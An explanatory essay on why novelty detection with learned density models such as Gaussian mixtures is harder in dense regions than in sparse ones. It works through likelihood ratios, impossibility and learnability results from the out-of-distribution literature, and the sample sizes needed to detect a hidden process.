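# Why Novelty Is Harder to Detect in Dense Regions of a Learned Model than in Sparse Ones

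## Dense and sparse regions of a learned distribution

Novelty detection is the task of identifying data from a source that was absent from a model's training data. Banks use it to catch new kinds of fraud, and network operators use it to catch uncatalogued attacks. The usual approach is to fit a probability distribution to the training data and flag observations that don't fit it. How well this works depends heavily on how much of the training data resembled the new observations. A single reading from a new source can be enough to raise suspicion if it falls where training data were scarce. Where training data were plentiful, each new reading looks ordinary, and the new source changes only the overall mix of readings.

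### From sensor readings to a mixture model

*Detecting Novel Processes with CANDIES* (Gruhl and Sick, 2016) starts with a machine that makes several kinds of part while two sensors monitor it. Each observation is a pair of numbers, one from each sensor, and can be plotted as a point in a plane. The points for each kind of part gather around a different spot, so three kinds of part form three clusters. A process is whatever causes such a cluster. It is known if it was present in the training data, and novel if it was absent from that data but has now begun to produce observations.

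We can describe the clusters numerically by dividing the plane into small squares, then dividing the fraction of readings in each square by the square's area. As the squares shrink, the result approaches the density p(x) at each point x. Adding up the density over a region gives the region's probability. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) point out in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that a density value alone cannot be interpreted as a probability. It can exceed 1. For example, a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a density of about 4 at its centre.

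A Gaussian mixture model builds the density for the whole plane out of simple pieces:

p(x) = Σ π_j N(x | μ_j, Σ_j)

The first Σ means "add up over all j". Each N is a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution centred at μ_j, with a covariance matrix Σ_j that sets its width in each direction and its tilt. Each Gaussian is called a component. The weights π_j are positive and sum to one, and π_j is the probability that the next observation comes from component j. Fitting the model means choosing weights, centres and covariances that make the training readings probable.

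Ideally, each component represents one physical process. Gruhl and Sick give two reasons for using Gaussians, but only the first supports this interpretation. Sensor values often result from many small random influences, whose sum tends towards a bell shape, so a process may well look like a Gaussian. The second reason is that a mixture with enough components can approximate any continuous density. However, the mixture may use four components to fit one banana-shaped process, in which case none of the four corresponds to a separate process in the machine.

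The formula also gives the probability that component j produced a particular reading, which is π_j N(x | μ_j, Σ_j) divided by p(x). These probabilities sum to one over all components, so none is left for a process outside the model, even when the reading is far from every cluster. Detecting novelty therefore requires a test in addition to the mixture.

### Where a dense region ends

A Gaussian density never reaches zero, so a cluster has no natural edge. Gruhl and Sick draw one using the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from a component's centre in units of the component's spread in that direction. Its square is

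Δ_j²(x) = (x − μ_j)ᵀ Σ_j⁻¹ (x − μ_j)

Suppose a component is centred at (10, 5), with a standard deviation of 2 on the first sensor and 0.5 on the second, and no correlation between them. The reading (14, 5) is 4 raw units from the centre, which is 2 standard deviations on the first sensor, so its Mahalanobis distance is 2. The reading (10, 7) is only 2 raw units away, but that is 4 standard deviations on the second sensor, so its Mahalanobis distance is 4.

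If readings come from a Gaussian in D dimensions, their squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution with D degrees of freedom. This is because rescaling each direction by its spread makes the squared distance a sum of D squared standard normal variables, which is the definition of chi-squared. For a chosen fraction α, the radius of the boundary is √ρ, where ρ is the value that the squared distance stays below with probability α. In two dimensions, ρ = −2 ln(1 − α). An α of 90% gives a ρ of 4.61 and a radius of 2.15. The radius is 1.47 at 66% and 2.45 at 95%, the default that Gruhl and Sick recommend.

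A point is in a dense region if it lies within the radius of at least one component, and in a sparse region otherwise. At 90%, (14, 5) is in the dense region of the component above and (10, 7) is outside it. The radius also grows with the number of sensors, because each extra direction adds some deviation. The 90% radius is 1.64 with one sensor and about 4.00 with ten.

This boundary ignores the weights π_j, so a point in a sparse region can have a higher density than a point in a dense one. Take two well-separated components of identical shape, one with weight 0.98 and the other with weight 0.02. In two dimensions, a component's density at its 90% boundary is a tenth of its density at the centre. The mixture density just outside the common component's boundary is then about five times as high as at the centre of the rare component. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*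 (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) sets out a different convention, which takes the smallest region that holds a chosen amount of probability. This amounts to a single cut-off on p(x). The two conventions agree for one Gaussian but can disagree badly for a mixture with very unequal weights. The component-by-component version seems the better fit when the question is whether a reading resembles any known process, however rare. Gruhl and Sick treat the transition between the regions as a choice that depends on the application.

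### Outliers, novel processes and drift

With α at 90%, one in ten readings from a healthy component lands beyond its boundary. If a machine reports 1,000 readings a day, up to 100 of them can fall in the sparse region even when nothing new is happening, or somewhat fewer if some land inside a neighbouring component. These readings are outliers, which are rare observations from a known process. Gruhl and Sick call any reading in the sparse region "suspicious" and use "novel" only for a process.

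Unlike an isolated outlier, a novel process keeps producing anomalies. *Novelty Detection for Multivariate Data Streams with Probabilistic Models* (2022), Gruhl's doctoral thesis, therefore treats a novelty as a collection of anomalies related in space or time. A single strange reading could be an outlier or the first sign of a novel process, and often nobody can tell which until more readings arrive.

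Ruff and colleagues use cats to explain a similar set of distinctions. If the known distribution covers cats, then a cat of a rare breed such as the LaPerm is an outlier, a dog is an anomaly from a different process, and a new breed of cat is a novelty. They then stop distinguishing the three because the methods for finding them are essentially the same. That reasoning depends on their definition, which places all three in regions of low probability. Individual readings from a novel process inside a dense region don't meet that definition. Such a process comes closer to what they call a group anomaly, a set of related points that can be anomalous together even when each point alone is normal.

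Drift is a change in a process the model already represents. For example, as a cutting tool wears down, the readings for one part might creep from a centre of 10 to a centre of 11 over a month. Gruhl and Sick distinguish drift from novelty and from obsoleteness, in which such a process stops. Others use "drift" more loosely. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) defines concept drift as any change in the underlying distribution over time. That definition would include the arrival of a novel process, although the review has a separate term, "concept evolution", for new classes.

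Drift and novelty are harder to tell apart in a data stream than in theory. For example, a single sensor might measure a known process with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a novel process with mean 2 and the same standard deviation begins to supply a quarter of the readings, the overall mean moves to 0.5 and the overall standard deviation rises to 1.32. Drift in the known process could produce the same two values, and only the finer shape of the distribution would distinguish the two cases. Mendelson and Lerner argue in *Online Cluster Drift Detection for Novelty Detection in Data Streams* that the two problems interfere with each other in online detection generally, so a detector should handle them jointly.

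### Where a new process can appear

In the earlier example of the machine with three clusters, suppose the components are centred at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 9), each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and α is still 90%.

A fault might produce readings around (10, 4). The nearest known centre would be 7.2 standard deviations away, far beyond the radius of 2.15, so nearly every reading from the fault would be suspicious.

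A new process might instead sit between known ones. Gruhl and Sick count this among the dense cases, but under their boundary, whether the region is dense depends on how far apart the known processes are. The point (2, 0), midway between the first two centres, is 2 standard deviations from each, so it lies in a dense region. The point (1, 4.5), midway between the first and third centres, is 4.6 standard deviations from the nearest centre, so it lies in a sparse region. For round components of this size, the midpoint is in a dense region when the centres are less than about 4.3 apart.

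The new process might also have the same centre as a known one. If it is centred at (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 0.5, half that of the known component, about one in 10,000 of its readings falls outside that component's boundary, compared with one in ten for the known process. Judged by distance from the centre, the novel readings look more typical than the known process's own. If the standard deviations also matched, both processes would have the same Gaussian distribution, and no statistic computed from the values of these two sensors could separate them.

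Besides position, the novel process's share of the incoming observations, ε, matters. *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* (2026) states the natural expectation that recognising new classes and detecting drift should both get easier as the classes move apart and as the new class's share grows. Its drift experiments use synthetic streams with shares from 5% to 30%.

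### From the low-density rule to the dense case

The use of density to detect novelty in neural networks goes back to Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. Bishop was concerned that industrial users could not be sure a trained network would stay reliable in routine use, where inputs that differed significantly from the training data were an important potential source of error. He proposed a quantitative measure of an input's novelty and demonstrated it on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. Nalisnick and colleagues describe the rule that grew out of this work, which is to fit a density model to the training inputs and refuse to make a prediction for any input whose density is low enough, since the network probably saw too few examples there to be trusted. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) suggests that the early success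 of this approach may have been a coincidence or may have depended on the small number of input dimensions. When there are many dimensions, a region of high density can contain very little of the total probability.

Even in two dimensions, the low-density rule assumes that novelties are spread evenly over the space where known data can occur, as *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) explains. The best test between a known and a novel distribution thresholds the likelihood ratio, which is the density of x under the novel distribution divided by its density under the known one. If the novel density is the same everywhere, thresholding this ratio is the same as flagging points with low known density. The rule is therefore optimal when the assumption holds, but it can perform arbitrarily badly when novelties cluster among the known data.

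There is no particular reason to expect a new kind of part, made by the same machine from the same steel, to give readings spread evenly over everything the sensors can register. An even spread would make the dense case look like a minor problem. In the example above, each dense region is a circle with an area of about 14.5. If the readings on each sensor span 20 units, the whole plane has an area of 400 and the three circles cover at most 11% of it, so roughly nine in ten evenly spread novelties would fall outside them.

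Gruhl and Sick wrote in 2016 that novelty is harder to detect in dense regions than in sparse ones, and that most existing methods address the sparse case. They built separate detectors for the two cases. Blanchard and colleagues had already made the underlying observation that a single novelty in a region where known data is dense will look like known data, whereas many novelties there make the data more concentrated than the known process alone would.

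Particle physicists ran into the same thing. Kuusela, Vatanen and colleagues (2011), in *Semi-supervised anomaly detection*, observed that standard detectors look in the tails of the known distribution, while many theories put the signal of a new particle in its bulk. In their demonstration they mixed 400 simulated Higgs boson events into 3,406 background events, once for each of four assumed masses. The statistical significance of the excess rose from 1.8 standard deviations at the lowest mass to 3.3 at the highest. They also found the heavier signals slightly easier to classify event by event, and they put this down to the lower background density where those signals lie. It isn't a clean experiment on density, since the signal's shape changes with the mass as well, but the direction is the expected one. (They also had to make the signal 5 to 50 times stronger than a real one would be.)

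The low-density rule uses a pointwise score, a number computed from one observation alone, such as −log p(x) or the distance to the nearest component, which a detector compares with a threshold. A whole-sample test checks whether a set of observations, taken together, fits the known distribution. In the earlier example, a narrow process sits on top of the component at (0, 0). Half of the component's own readings should fall within 1.18 standard deviations of the centre, so a sample of 200 should have about 100 readings there, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the narrow process supplies 30% of the readings, the average count rises to 126, which is 3.7 standard deviations above the expected count, even though every reading counted lies well inside the dense region.

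## What a single observation can show in each region

A whole-sample test can show that a narrow process has joined a known one, but not which readings came from the new process. Sensors record values but not their sources, so the only way to sort the readings is to estimate how likely each value is to have come from the new process.

### The probability that a reading is novel

As before, p(x) is the density of the known processes and ε is the novel process's share. Write q(x) for the density of the novel process. Among N readings, about εN come from the novel process, and about εN q(x) dx of these fall in a tiny interval of width dx around x. The known processes contribute about (1 − ε)N p(x) dx readings to the same interval. The probability that a reading at x is novel is the novel part of the total, and N and dx cancel:

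P(novel | x) = ε q(x) / ((1 − ε) p(x) + ε q(x))

Odds are easier to handle than probabilities here. Dividing the novel part by the known part gives

odds of novel to known = ε / (1 − ε) × q(x) / p(x)

The first factor depends only on the share, and the second is the likelihood ratio. The reading affects the odds only through this ratio, so a low p(x) by itself doesn't raise them. If a value is equally rare under the known processes and the novel one, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

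*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) derives the same formula for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means deciding whether an input comes from a distribution other than the training one. Statisticians who run thousands of tests at once also use this formula. They call the probability that an observation is *not* novel its local false discovery rate. *Comment* (2008), a response to Bradley Efron's two-group model of such testing, treats this rate as the fundamental quantity, rather than the more familiar p-value.

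### The same process in two places

Suppose the known process is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The novel process is also Gaussian, with standard deviation 0.3, and supplies 2% of the readings. The prior odds that a reading is novel are therefore 1 to 49, so the likelihood ratio must exceed 49 for novelty to be the more likely explanation.

If the novel process is centered at 5, deep in the sparse region, its density at x = 5 is 1.33, while the known density there is about 0.0000015. The ratio is near 890,000, so a reading at 5 is novel with probability above 99.9%. If the same process, with the same width and share, is centered at 0, its density at x = 0 is still 1.33, but the known density is 0.40. The ratio is then only 3.3, and the probability that a reading at 0 is novel is about 6%, the highest for any reading in this case.

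| Centre of the novel process | Reading | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the reading is novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 | 890,000 | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 4.4 | 7,200 | 99.3% |
| 5 | 4.1 | 165 | 77% |
| 0 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 6.4% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 4.1% |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.04% |

When the novel process is centred at 5, even a reading of 4.1, three of its standard deviations towards the known cluster, is probably novel. If the process is centred at 0 instead, no reading is more likely to be novel than known unless more than 23% of readings come from the novel process.

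A low-density threshold works very well in the sparse case. Flagging everything more than 4.02 from zero catches all but about 1 in 2,000 novel readings and flags about 6 in 100,000 known ones. In the dense case, the threshold never flags 0, the most suspicious reading, because p(x) is highest there. A threshold that flags 5% of known readings flags only those more than 1.96 from zero, and fewer than one novel reading in ten billion is that far away. The novel readings even have a higher average log density under the known model than the known readings do, −0.96 against −1.42. Zhang and Wischik use this same arrangement, a narrow Gaussian inside a wide one, to argue that such a result should not seem paradoxical, since it follows from basic probability and needs no special explanation from deep learning.

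The p-value fails in the same way. A reading at 2.5 has a two-sided p-value of 0.012, which many analysts would call significant, but a narrow process at 0 has essentially no chance of producing it. The reading at 0, near where that process's readings would fall, has a p-value of 1.

No score that uses one reading at a time can do better in the dense case than the likelihood ratio, q(x)/p(x). Adding a small region to the set of flagged values raises the false positive rate by p(x) and the detection rate by q(x) for each unit of width. The best way to stay within a given false positive rate is therefore to flag the regions where q(x)/p(x) is largest and work down until the limit is reached. This is the idea behind the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) applies it to OOD detection, where the likelihood ratio gives the highest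 detection rate at every false positive rate, and a change in the relative weight given to the two errors moves only the threshold.

For the process at 0, the best detector with a 5% false positive rate flags a narrow band from −0.063 to 0.063, which includes 17% of the novel readings. Out of 10,000 readings, 200 are novel, and the detector flags 33 of those along with 490 known ones.

Benchmarks usually summarise a score by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random novel observation as more suspicious than a random known one. Chance gives 0.5. In the dense case, the low-density score has an AUROC of 0.19 and the likelihood ratio has an AUROC of 0.81. AUROC does not account for the share of readings that are novel. At a 2% share, even the reading that the likelihood ratio ranks as most suspicious has at most a 6.4% chance of being novel.

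A single observation can still reveal novelty in a dense region, because detection depends on the ratio and not on p(x) alone. When the two centres coincide, the ratio there is 1 divided by the novel standard deviation, so it passes 49 once that standard deviation falls below about 0.02. A jammed sensor that returns almost the same value every time could be that narrow. More sensors also help. With ten independent sensors and a novel process that has a standard deviation of 0.3 on each, the ratio at the centre is 3.33 to the tenth power, or about 170,000, and a typical observation from that process has about a 97% probability of being novel. A low-density threshold would still miss it, but computing the ratio requires knowing or guessing that the new process is narrow and where it is centred.

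### When nobody knows the novel distribution

In practice q(x) is unknown, so a detector needs a stand-in for it. A constant q(x) gives the low-density rule. Zhang and Wischik show that several image detectors are likelihood-ratio tests with other stand-ins, such as a density fitted to a broad collection of pictures or one that favours images that compress well. They consider it an open question how well any stand-in works for novelties it doesn't resemble. In the running example, a detector with a constant q(x) flags the tails, and one with a narrow q(x) at 0 flags the middle. Each is nearly useless for the novelty that the other is suited to detect.

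Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that this kind of trade-off is unavoidable. Their Proposition 1 covers any score that depends on a single observation, including scores that use the exact density p(x). If different observations can share a score, there are novel distributions for which the detector does no better than random guessing, because its detection rate equals its false positive rate at every threshold.

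The proof constructs such a distribution by first sorting all possible observations into groups with equal scores. Within a group, it moves some probability from one part to the rest, which leaves the group's total unchanged. It does this in enough groups to make the new distribution differ from the known one, with some observations rarer and others more common. The scores still have exactly the same distribution as before, so any threshold flags the same fraction of novel observations as of known ones.

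If the score is the density, each group is a contour of equal density. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a round two-dimensional Gaussian, whose contours are circles. They construct one undetectable alternative by drawing points from the Gaussian and flipping the sign of a point's second coordinate whenever its two coordinates have opposite signs. This empties two opposite quadrants and doubles the share of points in the other two. They construct another by sliding every point around its circle onto a diagonal line. Either change would be obvious in a scatter plot, but the points' densities under the original Gaussian follow the same distribution in all three cases.

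These alternatives must all lie in the dense region. To match the known process in density, a novel process must put the same probability between any two contours, so 90% of its probability falls inside the contour that holds 90% of the known readings. A process far out in the sparse region can't do that, so density fails this way only for processes in the same region as the known data.

The construction requires different observations to share a score, but it also limits detectors that give every reading a different score, such as the raw value of a single sensor. A detector must eventually decide whether to flag each reading, and many readings receive the same decision. The construction can then be applied to the decision instead of the score, so for every fixed flagging rule there are alternative processes that the rule cannot distinguish from the known one.

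Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, extend the argument to several novel distributions. They construct two that differ from each other and from the known distribution but share its distribution of scores, so the score can't distinguish any of the three. They also found a milder version of the problem in real detectors trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The detectors separated most unfamiliar images from familiar ones, but the scores for different kinds of unfamiliar image overlapped heavily. To address this, they used a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps, and recorded many statistics as it reconstructed each image. This helped identify the kind of novelty. The extra statistics leave fewer alternatives that look alike, but some will remain under any final yes-or-no rule.

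Proposition 1 proves that such alternatives exist but does not establish how often they occur. A new process in a factory is unlikely to match the known one on every density contour, but a near match is almost as hard to detect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that anyone who evaluates a detector should state which novelties it is meant to find.

### How much error overlap causes

Proposition 2 of Zhang and colleagues shows that no single-observation test is free of error, even with complete knowledge of both distributions, if the novel process has a positive probability of landing in the known process's support (roughly, the set of values it can produce). A perfect test would have to accept every value the known process can produce and reject every value the novel process can produce, but some values belong to both groups.

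Taken alone, this doesn't separate dense regions from sparse ones. A Gaussian's support is the whole line, so the known process and the process at 5 overlap everywhere, and perfect detection is impossible there too. What differs is the amount of unavoidable error. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, give a lower bound on it, which in this notation is

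minimum error = ∫ min{(1 − ε) p(x), ε q(x)} dx

At each value x, the best rule picks the likelier source and is wrong whenever the reading came from the other one. When the novel process produces 2% of readings and is at 5, the integral gives a minimum error of about 4 per 100,000 readings. When the novel process is at 0, ε q(x) is the smaller term everywhere, so the integral equals ε. The minimum error is then 2%, and the best rule never flags anything.

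When known and novel readings overlap, a wrong model of the known process can detect novelty better than a perfect one. Zhang and colleagues construct a model whose density is proportional to p(x)/q(x). Thresholding this density is the same as thresholding the likelihood ratio, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no other score does better against q. The construction requires p(x)/q(x) to have a finite integral, which it does in the running example if the sensor registers only values from −3 to 3. The resulting model assigns its lowest density to 0, the most common reading, and makes readings near ±3 more than 10¹⁹ times as dense as readings near 0. It describes the machine very badly, but its AUROC for detecting novelty is 0.81, compared with 0.19 for a low-density rule based on the true p(x).

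Zhang and colleagues also found an example with images. The true density of a set of photographs is unknown, so they used a trained image generator, GLOW, and treated its distribution as the true one. They drew 40,000 images from it and trained a smaller GLOW model on them, deliberately stopping early. The smaller model fitted the original model's images worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45 for the original. Yet it was better at separating them from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96, because its errors had lowered the density of the faces more than that of the original model's images.

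That is a small gain on one pair of datasets, and it gives no reason to train models badly. An error that happens to help against faces could hurt against something else. But the experiment does show that a better fit to the known data need not improve detection. (Zhang and colleagues themselves count this oddity as a reason to doubt that familiar image datasets overlap at all.)

### What training on known data can teach a detector

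The minimum error assumes a detector designed with knowledge of p, q and ε. A real detector learns only from samples of the known processes. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask when those samples are enough. They consider a family of situations, each with its own known and novel distributions, and a class of detectors. Detection is learnable if some algorithm, trained only on known data, approaches the lowest error in that class in every situation in the family as the data grow. In the families they mostly study, the share can take any value, and the algorithm doesn't know it.

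The running example shows why no algorithm can meet this definition when novel and familiar readings overlap. If novel readings at 0 make up 2% of the total, the best rule flags nothing. If they make up 50%, the best rule flags every reading within about 0.49 of the centre and still gets 24% of readings wrong. The training data look the same in both cases, so the algorithm must produce the same detector, which can't be the best rule for both.

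Fang and colleagues express this as a condition on how error varies with ε, the share of novel inputs. A fixed detector's error is (1 − ε) times its false positive rate plus ε times its miss rate, so it plots as a straight line against ε. The lowest possible error is zero when ε is 0, where the best rule flags nothing, and returns to zero as ε approaches 1, where the best rule flags everything. If the two distributions overlap, the lowest possible error rises above zero in between, so no single straight line can match it. The researchers also tested a standard detector that uses a neural network's outputs, training it on 15,000 to 25,000 samples. When the distributions overlapped, its error formed straight lines that did not match the curve of lowest possible error.

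The strictest version of their theorem applies to neural-network detectors when the known data form a single class. In that case, any overlap in the family rules out learnability. They conjecture that some overlapping cases become learnable when several known classes already overlap with each other, because the best error on known data is then no longer zero.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that judging detectors by AUROC doesn't avoid the problem, even though AUROC ignores the share of novel readings. The novel distribution is still unknown, and the best ranking depends on it. Readings near 0 should rank as the most suspicious if the novel process is centered at 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, but as the least suspicious if its standard deviation is 3. Each ranking has an AUROC of about 0.8 on the process it suits and about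 0.2 on the other.

Garov and Chaudhuri relax the definition by fixing the share in advance. This removes the need to guess between rules, so detection becomes learnable in some families with overlap. The result is weaker than it sounds, because "learnable" means only that the error is close to the minimum. In the running example, at a 2% share, a detector that never flags anything meets that standard.

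Learning to detect novelty can be hard even when the supports don't overlap, because a finite sample leaves gaps where the novel process might lie. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that for any learning rule, there is a situation with disjoint supports in which its expected error is at least ε(1 − ε), where ε is the share of observations that are novel. This holds even when the amount of training data may vary with the situation and the algorithm may choose any detector. When ε is 2%, the bound is 1.96%, slightly below the 2% error of never flagging anything.

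Learning is possible if every novel value is guaranteed to lie more than a distance τ from the known support. A detector can then accept everything within τ of a training observation and flag the rest. It never accepts a novel value, and it wrongly flags fewer and fewer known ones as the training data grow. Garov and Chaudhuri get similar results without a fixed gap if the known and novel supports are disjoint and one of the densities can't change too abruptly. In both cases, novel values can't cluster where known values are dense, so the positive results apply to the sparse case.

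Missing a novel reading in a dense region may do little harm if only the prediction matters. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that a classifier might handle such an input well when the input lies far from any class boundary. Paplhám and colleagues note that the likelihood ratio does not account for prediction errors, so the best score for detecting novelty can differ from the best score for finding inputs the model gets wrong. A maintenance engineer who wants to know whether a new fault has started needs to detect the novel reading even when the model's prediction is correct.

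### Decisions about one reading and about many

These limits apply to decisions about one observation at a time. Zhang and colleagues study that setting because a system that checks inputs before passing them to a classifier has to decide on each one as it arrives. Someone monitoring a process can often wait for more readings. In the running example, adding the narrow process at 0 raises the overall density there from 0.399 to 0.418, about 5%, which a whole-sample test can detect given enough readings.

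*Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) presents a test of whether a large set of normally distributed measurements all have mean zero or a small fraction do not. The test pools the evidence from all the measurements and doesn't require specifying the size or number of the non-zero means beforehand.

More data helps only if the detector keeps the right information. A million density scores are no more useful than one against the alternatives in Proposition 1, because the scores have the same distribution under both processes. The coordinates would distinguish the two processes quickly. In the example with two empty quadrants, the known process has about a one-in-a-million chance of leaving both empty for 20 points in a row.

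Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that a batch of unlabelled test data could also give a reliable estimate of the share, removing one obstacle to learning. That seems too optimistic when q is unknown. A 2% share of the narrow process produces exactly the same overall distribution as a 4% share of a process that behaves like the narrow one half the time and like the known one otherwise. No number of readings can distinguish the two without a further assumption about what the new process looks like.

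## How many observations reveal a hidden process

We can estimate how many readings it takes to detect a novel process by choosing a range of sensor values and counting the readings that land there. Suppose the range holds a fraction b of the known process's readings and a fraction s of the novel one's. If only the known process is running, n readings put about nb in the range, with a standard deviation of √(nb(1 − b)). If the novel process supplies a share ε, the expected count becomes n((1 − ε)b + εs), which is higher by nε(s − b). Setting this excess equal to z standard deviations and solving for n gives

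n ≈ z² b(1 − b) / (ε²(s − b)²)

### The same 2% in two places

In the running example, the novel process supplies 2% of the readings and has a standard deviation of 0.3, compared with 1 for the known process. When the novel process is centred at 0, the range from −0.5 to 0.5 holds 38.3% of the known readings and 90.4% of the novel ones. An excess of three standard deviations then requires about 19,500 readings. If all of them came from the known process, the expected count in the range would be about 7,470, and the standard deviation of that count would be 68. The novel process raises the expected count by about 200.

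When the novel process is centred at 5, nearly all its readings lie beyond 4, where the known process puts only 3 in 100,000. The formula now asks for 0.7 of a reading, which is absurd, since only one reading in 50 is novel. It fails because it assumes a bell-shaped count, and a count that is nearly always zero doesn't have that shape. What matters here is the wait for novel readings to arrive. On average, k of them arrive within

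n ≈ k / ε

readings, so three take about 150. The known process has about 2 chances in 100 million of producing three readings beyond 4 in that time.

Requiring three readings beyond 4 is stricter than necessary. Under the known process, the probability of one such reading among the first 50 is 0.16%, close to the 0.135% of a three-standard-deviation excess. For equal evidence, the dense case therefore needs nearly 400 times as many readings as the sparse case, rather than 130 times. The known process also produces a reading beyond 4 about once in 32,000, so these readings are evidence of a hidden process only when they occur more often than that. *Unknown Unknowns* (Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues, 2026) counts a rare event that occurs at its predicted rate as a successful prediction.

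Canonero and Cowan (2026), in *Discovery Sensitivity for a Counting Experiment with Background Uncertainty*, discuss a formula that covers both cases. If a new process adds S expected events to a known background of B, the typical significance in standard deviations is

Z ≈ √(2[(S + B) ln(1 + S/B) − S])

When S is much smaller than B, the full formula reduces to S/√B, which particle physicists have long used. For three novel readings against a background of 0.005, S/√B gives about 44 standard deviations, while the full formula gives 5.7 and the exact probability corresponds to 5.5.

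These sample sizes are averages, so a detector that stops after that many readings misses the novel process roughly half the time. For a 95% chance of detecting it, the sparse case needs about 315 readings and the dense case about 47,000.

The gap widens as the novel process becomes rarer. Halving the share doubles the wait in the sparse region and quadruples it in the dense one:

| Share of novel readings | Process at 5: three readings beyond 4 | Process at 0: three-standard-deviation excess within 0.5 |
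|---|---|---|
| 2% | 150 | 19,500 |
| 1% | 300 | 78,000 |
| 0.5% | 600 | 313,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 7.8 million |

At 1,000 readings a day, the last row means three days in one case and 21 years in the other.

Whether a region counts as sparse for this purpose depends on the share as well as on the known density. The two formulas agree, for three readings and three standard deviations, when b is about a third of ε. Beyond 4, that happens at a share of about 1 in 10,000. For a rarer process, stray known readings start to obscure the novel ones and the quadratic rule takes over. (Moving the threshold further out postpones this, at the cost of missing some novel readings.)

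### The limit for any test

Counting wastes some information, because a reading at 0.49 counts as much as one at 0. The likelihood ratio supplies better weights. Score each reading as q(x)/p(x) − 1, where q is the novel density and p the known one. Under the known process the score averages zero, and its variance is

χ² = ∫ q(x)²/p(x) dx − 1

which is the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions. A share ε of novel readings raises the average score by εχ². Over n readings the total rises by nεχ², against a standard deviation of √(nχ²), so a rise of z standard deviations takes

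n ≈ z² / (ε²χ²)

For a process centered at 0 with standard deviation σ below √2, the integral is χ² = 1/(σ√(2 − σ²)) − 1. With σ = 0.3, χ² is 1.41 and n is about 16,000. Simple counting takes 19,500 readings, so knowing the novel distribution perfectly reduces the number needed by less than a fifth. Most of the readings are needed because of the overlap itself.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, arrive at the same formula for a different problem, which is how many test questions an auditor must check to find out whether a language model saw some of them in training. They also prove a limit on power, which is how often a test reports a novelty that is present:

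power ≤ false positive rate + ½√((1 + ε²χ²)ⁿ − 1)

After 150 readings, the sparse detector has received three novel readings on average. At that point, this bound limits the power of any test in the dense case to less than 20% at a 5% false positive rate. The bound is loose, and a Gaussian approximation puts the best achievable power closer to 9%.

The sample-size formula is much less reliable when it gives a small n. For the process at 5, χ² is about 1.2 million, and the formula gives a sample size of a fiftieth of one reading. Shihab and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. They used the Gaussian formula to plan audits in nine settings that had passed their validity checks, and the planned sample sizes failed in all nine. Simulating the actual test beforehand gave sizes that worked, though they tended to be larger than necessary.

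The estimates so far assume that the detector checks a single range chosen in advance. If it must search 100 separate ranges of equal quality and keep its overall false positive rate at 0.135%, an excess in any one range must reach 4.2 standard deviations instead of 3 to count as a detection. This roughly doubles the data needed, to about 38,000 readings. *Look everywhere effects in anomaly detection* (2025) describes this loss of sensitivity in particle searches, where adding ranges that contain no signal makes the largest excess more likely to be due to chance.

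Detection is even harder when the detector must learn the shape of the novelty from the same data. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (2026) explains that a classifier trained to separate new data from background has almost nothing to learn when the novel share is tiny, so it tends to fit random differences between the two samples. Its efficiency therefore falls as the share shrinks, which adds to the quadratic growth in the number of observations needed.

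### Errors in the learned model

The calculation for the dense case took b as known exactly, but a detector has only an estimate of it from the fitted model. In the example, the novel process raises the probability of landing within 0.5 of the centre from 0.383 to 0.393, an increase of 2.7%. A model fitted with a standard deviation of 1.03 instead of 1 underestimates the central probability by about 2.7%, so it produces the same apparent excess on a healthy machine. A fitted standard deviation of 0.97 hides the novel process completely.

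More test data cannot remove this error, because the excess it causes grows in proportion to n while chance variation grows only with √n. With the standard deviation of 1.03, a healthy machine shows an excess of about 3 standard deviations after 19,500 readings and about 9 after 195,000, so collecting more readings makes the false alarm more convincing.

Someone who knows roughly how wrong the model might be can allow for it. Canonero and Cowan calculate the significance by dividing the expected excess by √(B + σ_B²) instead of √B, where σ_B is the uncertainty in the expected background. If that uncertainty is a fixed fraction of the background, the significance stops growing once σ_B dominates. In the example, it cannot exceed 2.7% divided by that fraction. With an uncertainty of 1%, the limit is 2.7 standard deviations however long the machine runs. With an uncertainty of 0.5%, the significance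 reaches three standard deviations after about 28,000 readings.

The sparse case tolerates much larger errors in the model. If the true probability of a reading beyond 4 were ten times what the model predicts, the known process would still have only about 2 chances in 100,000 of producing three such readings out of 150. A hundredfold error would raise that chance to about 1%. This is a real concern for sensors with occasional glitches, but the comparable error in the dense case is only 2.7%.

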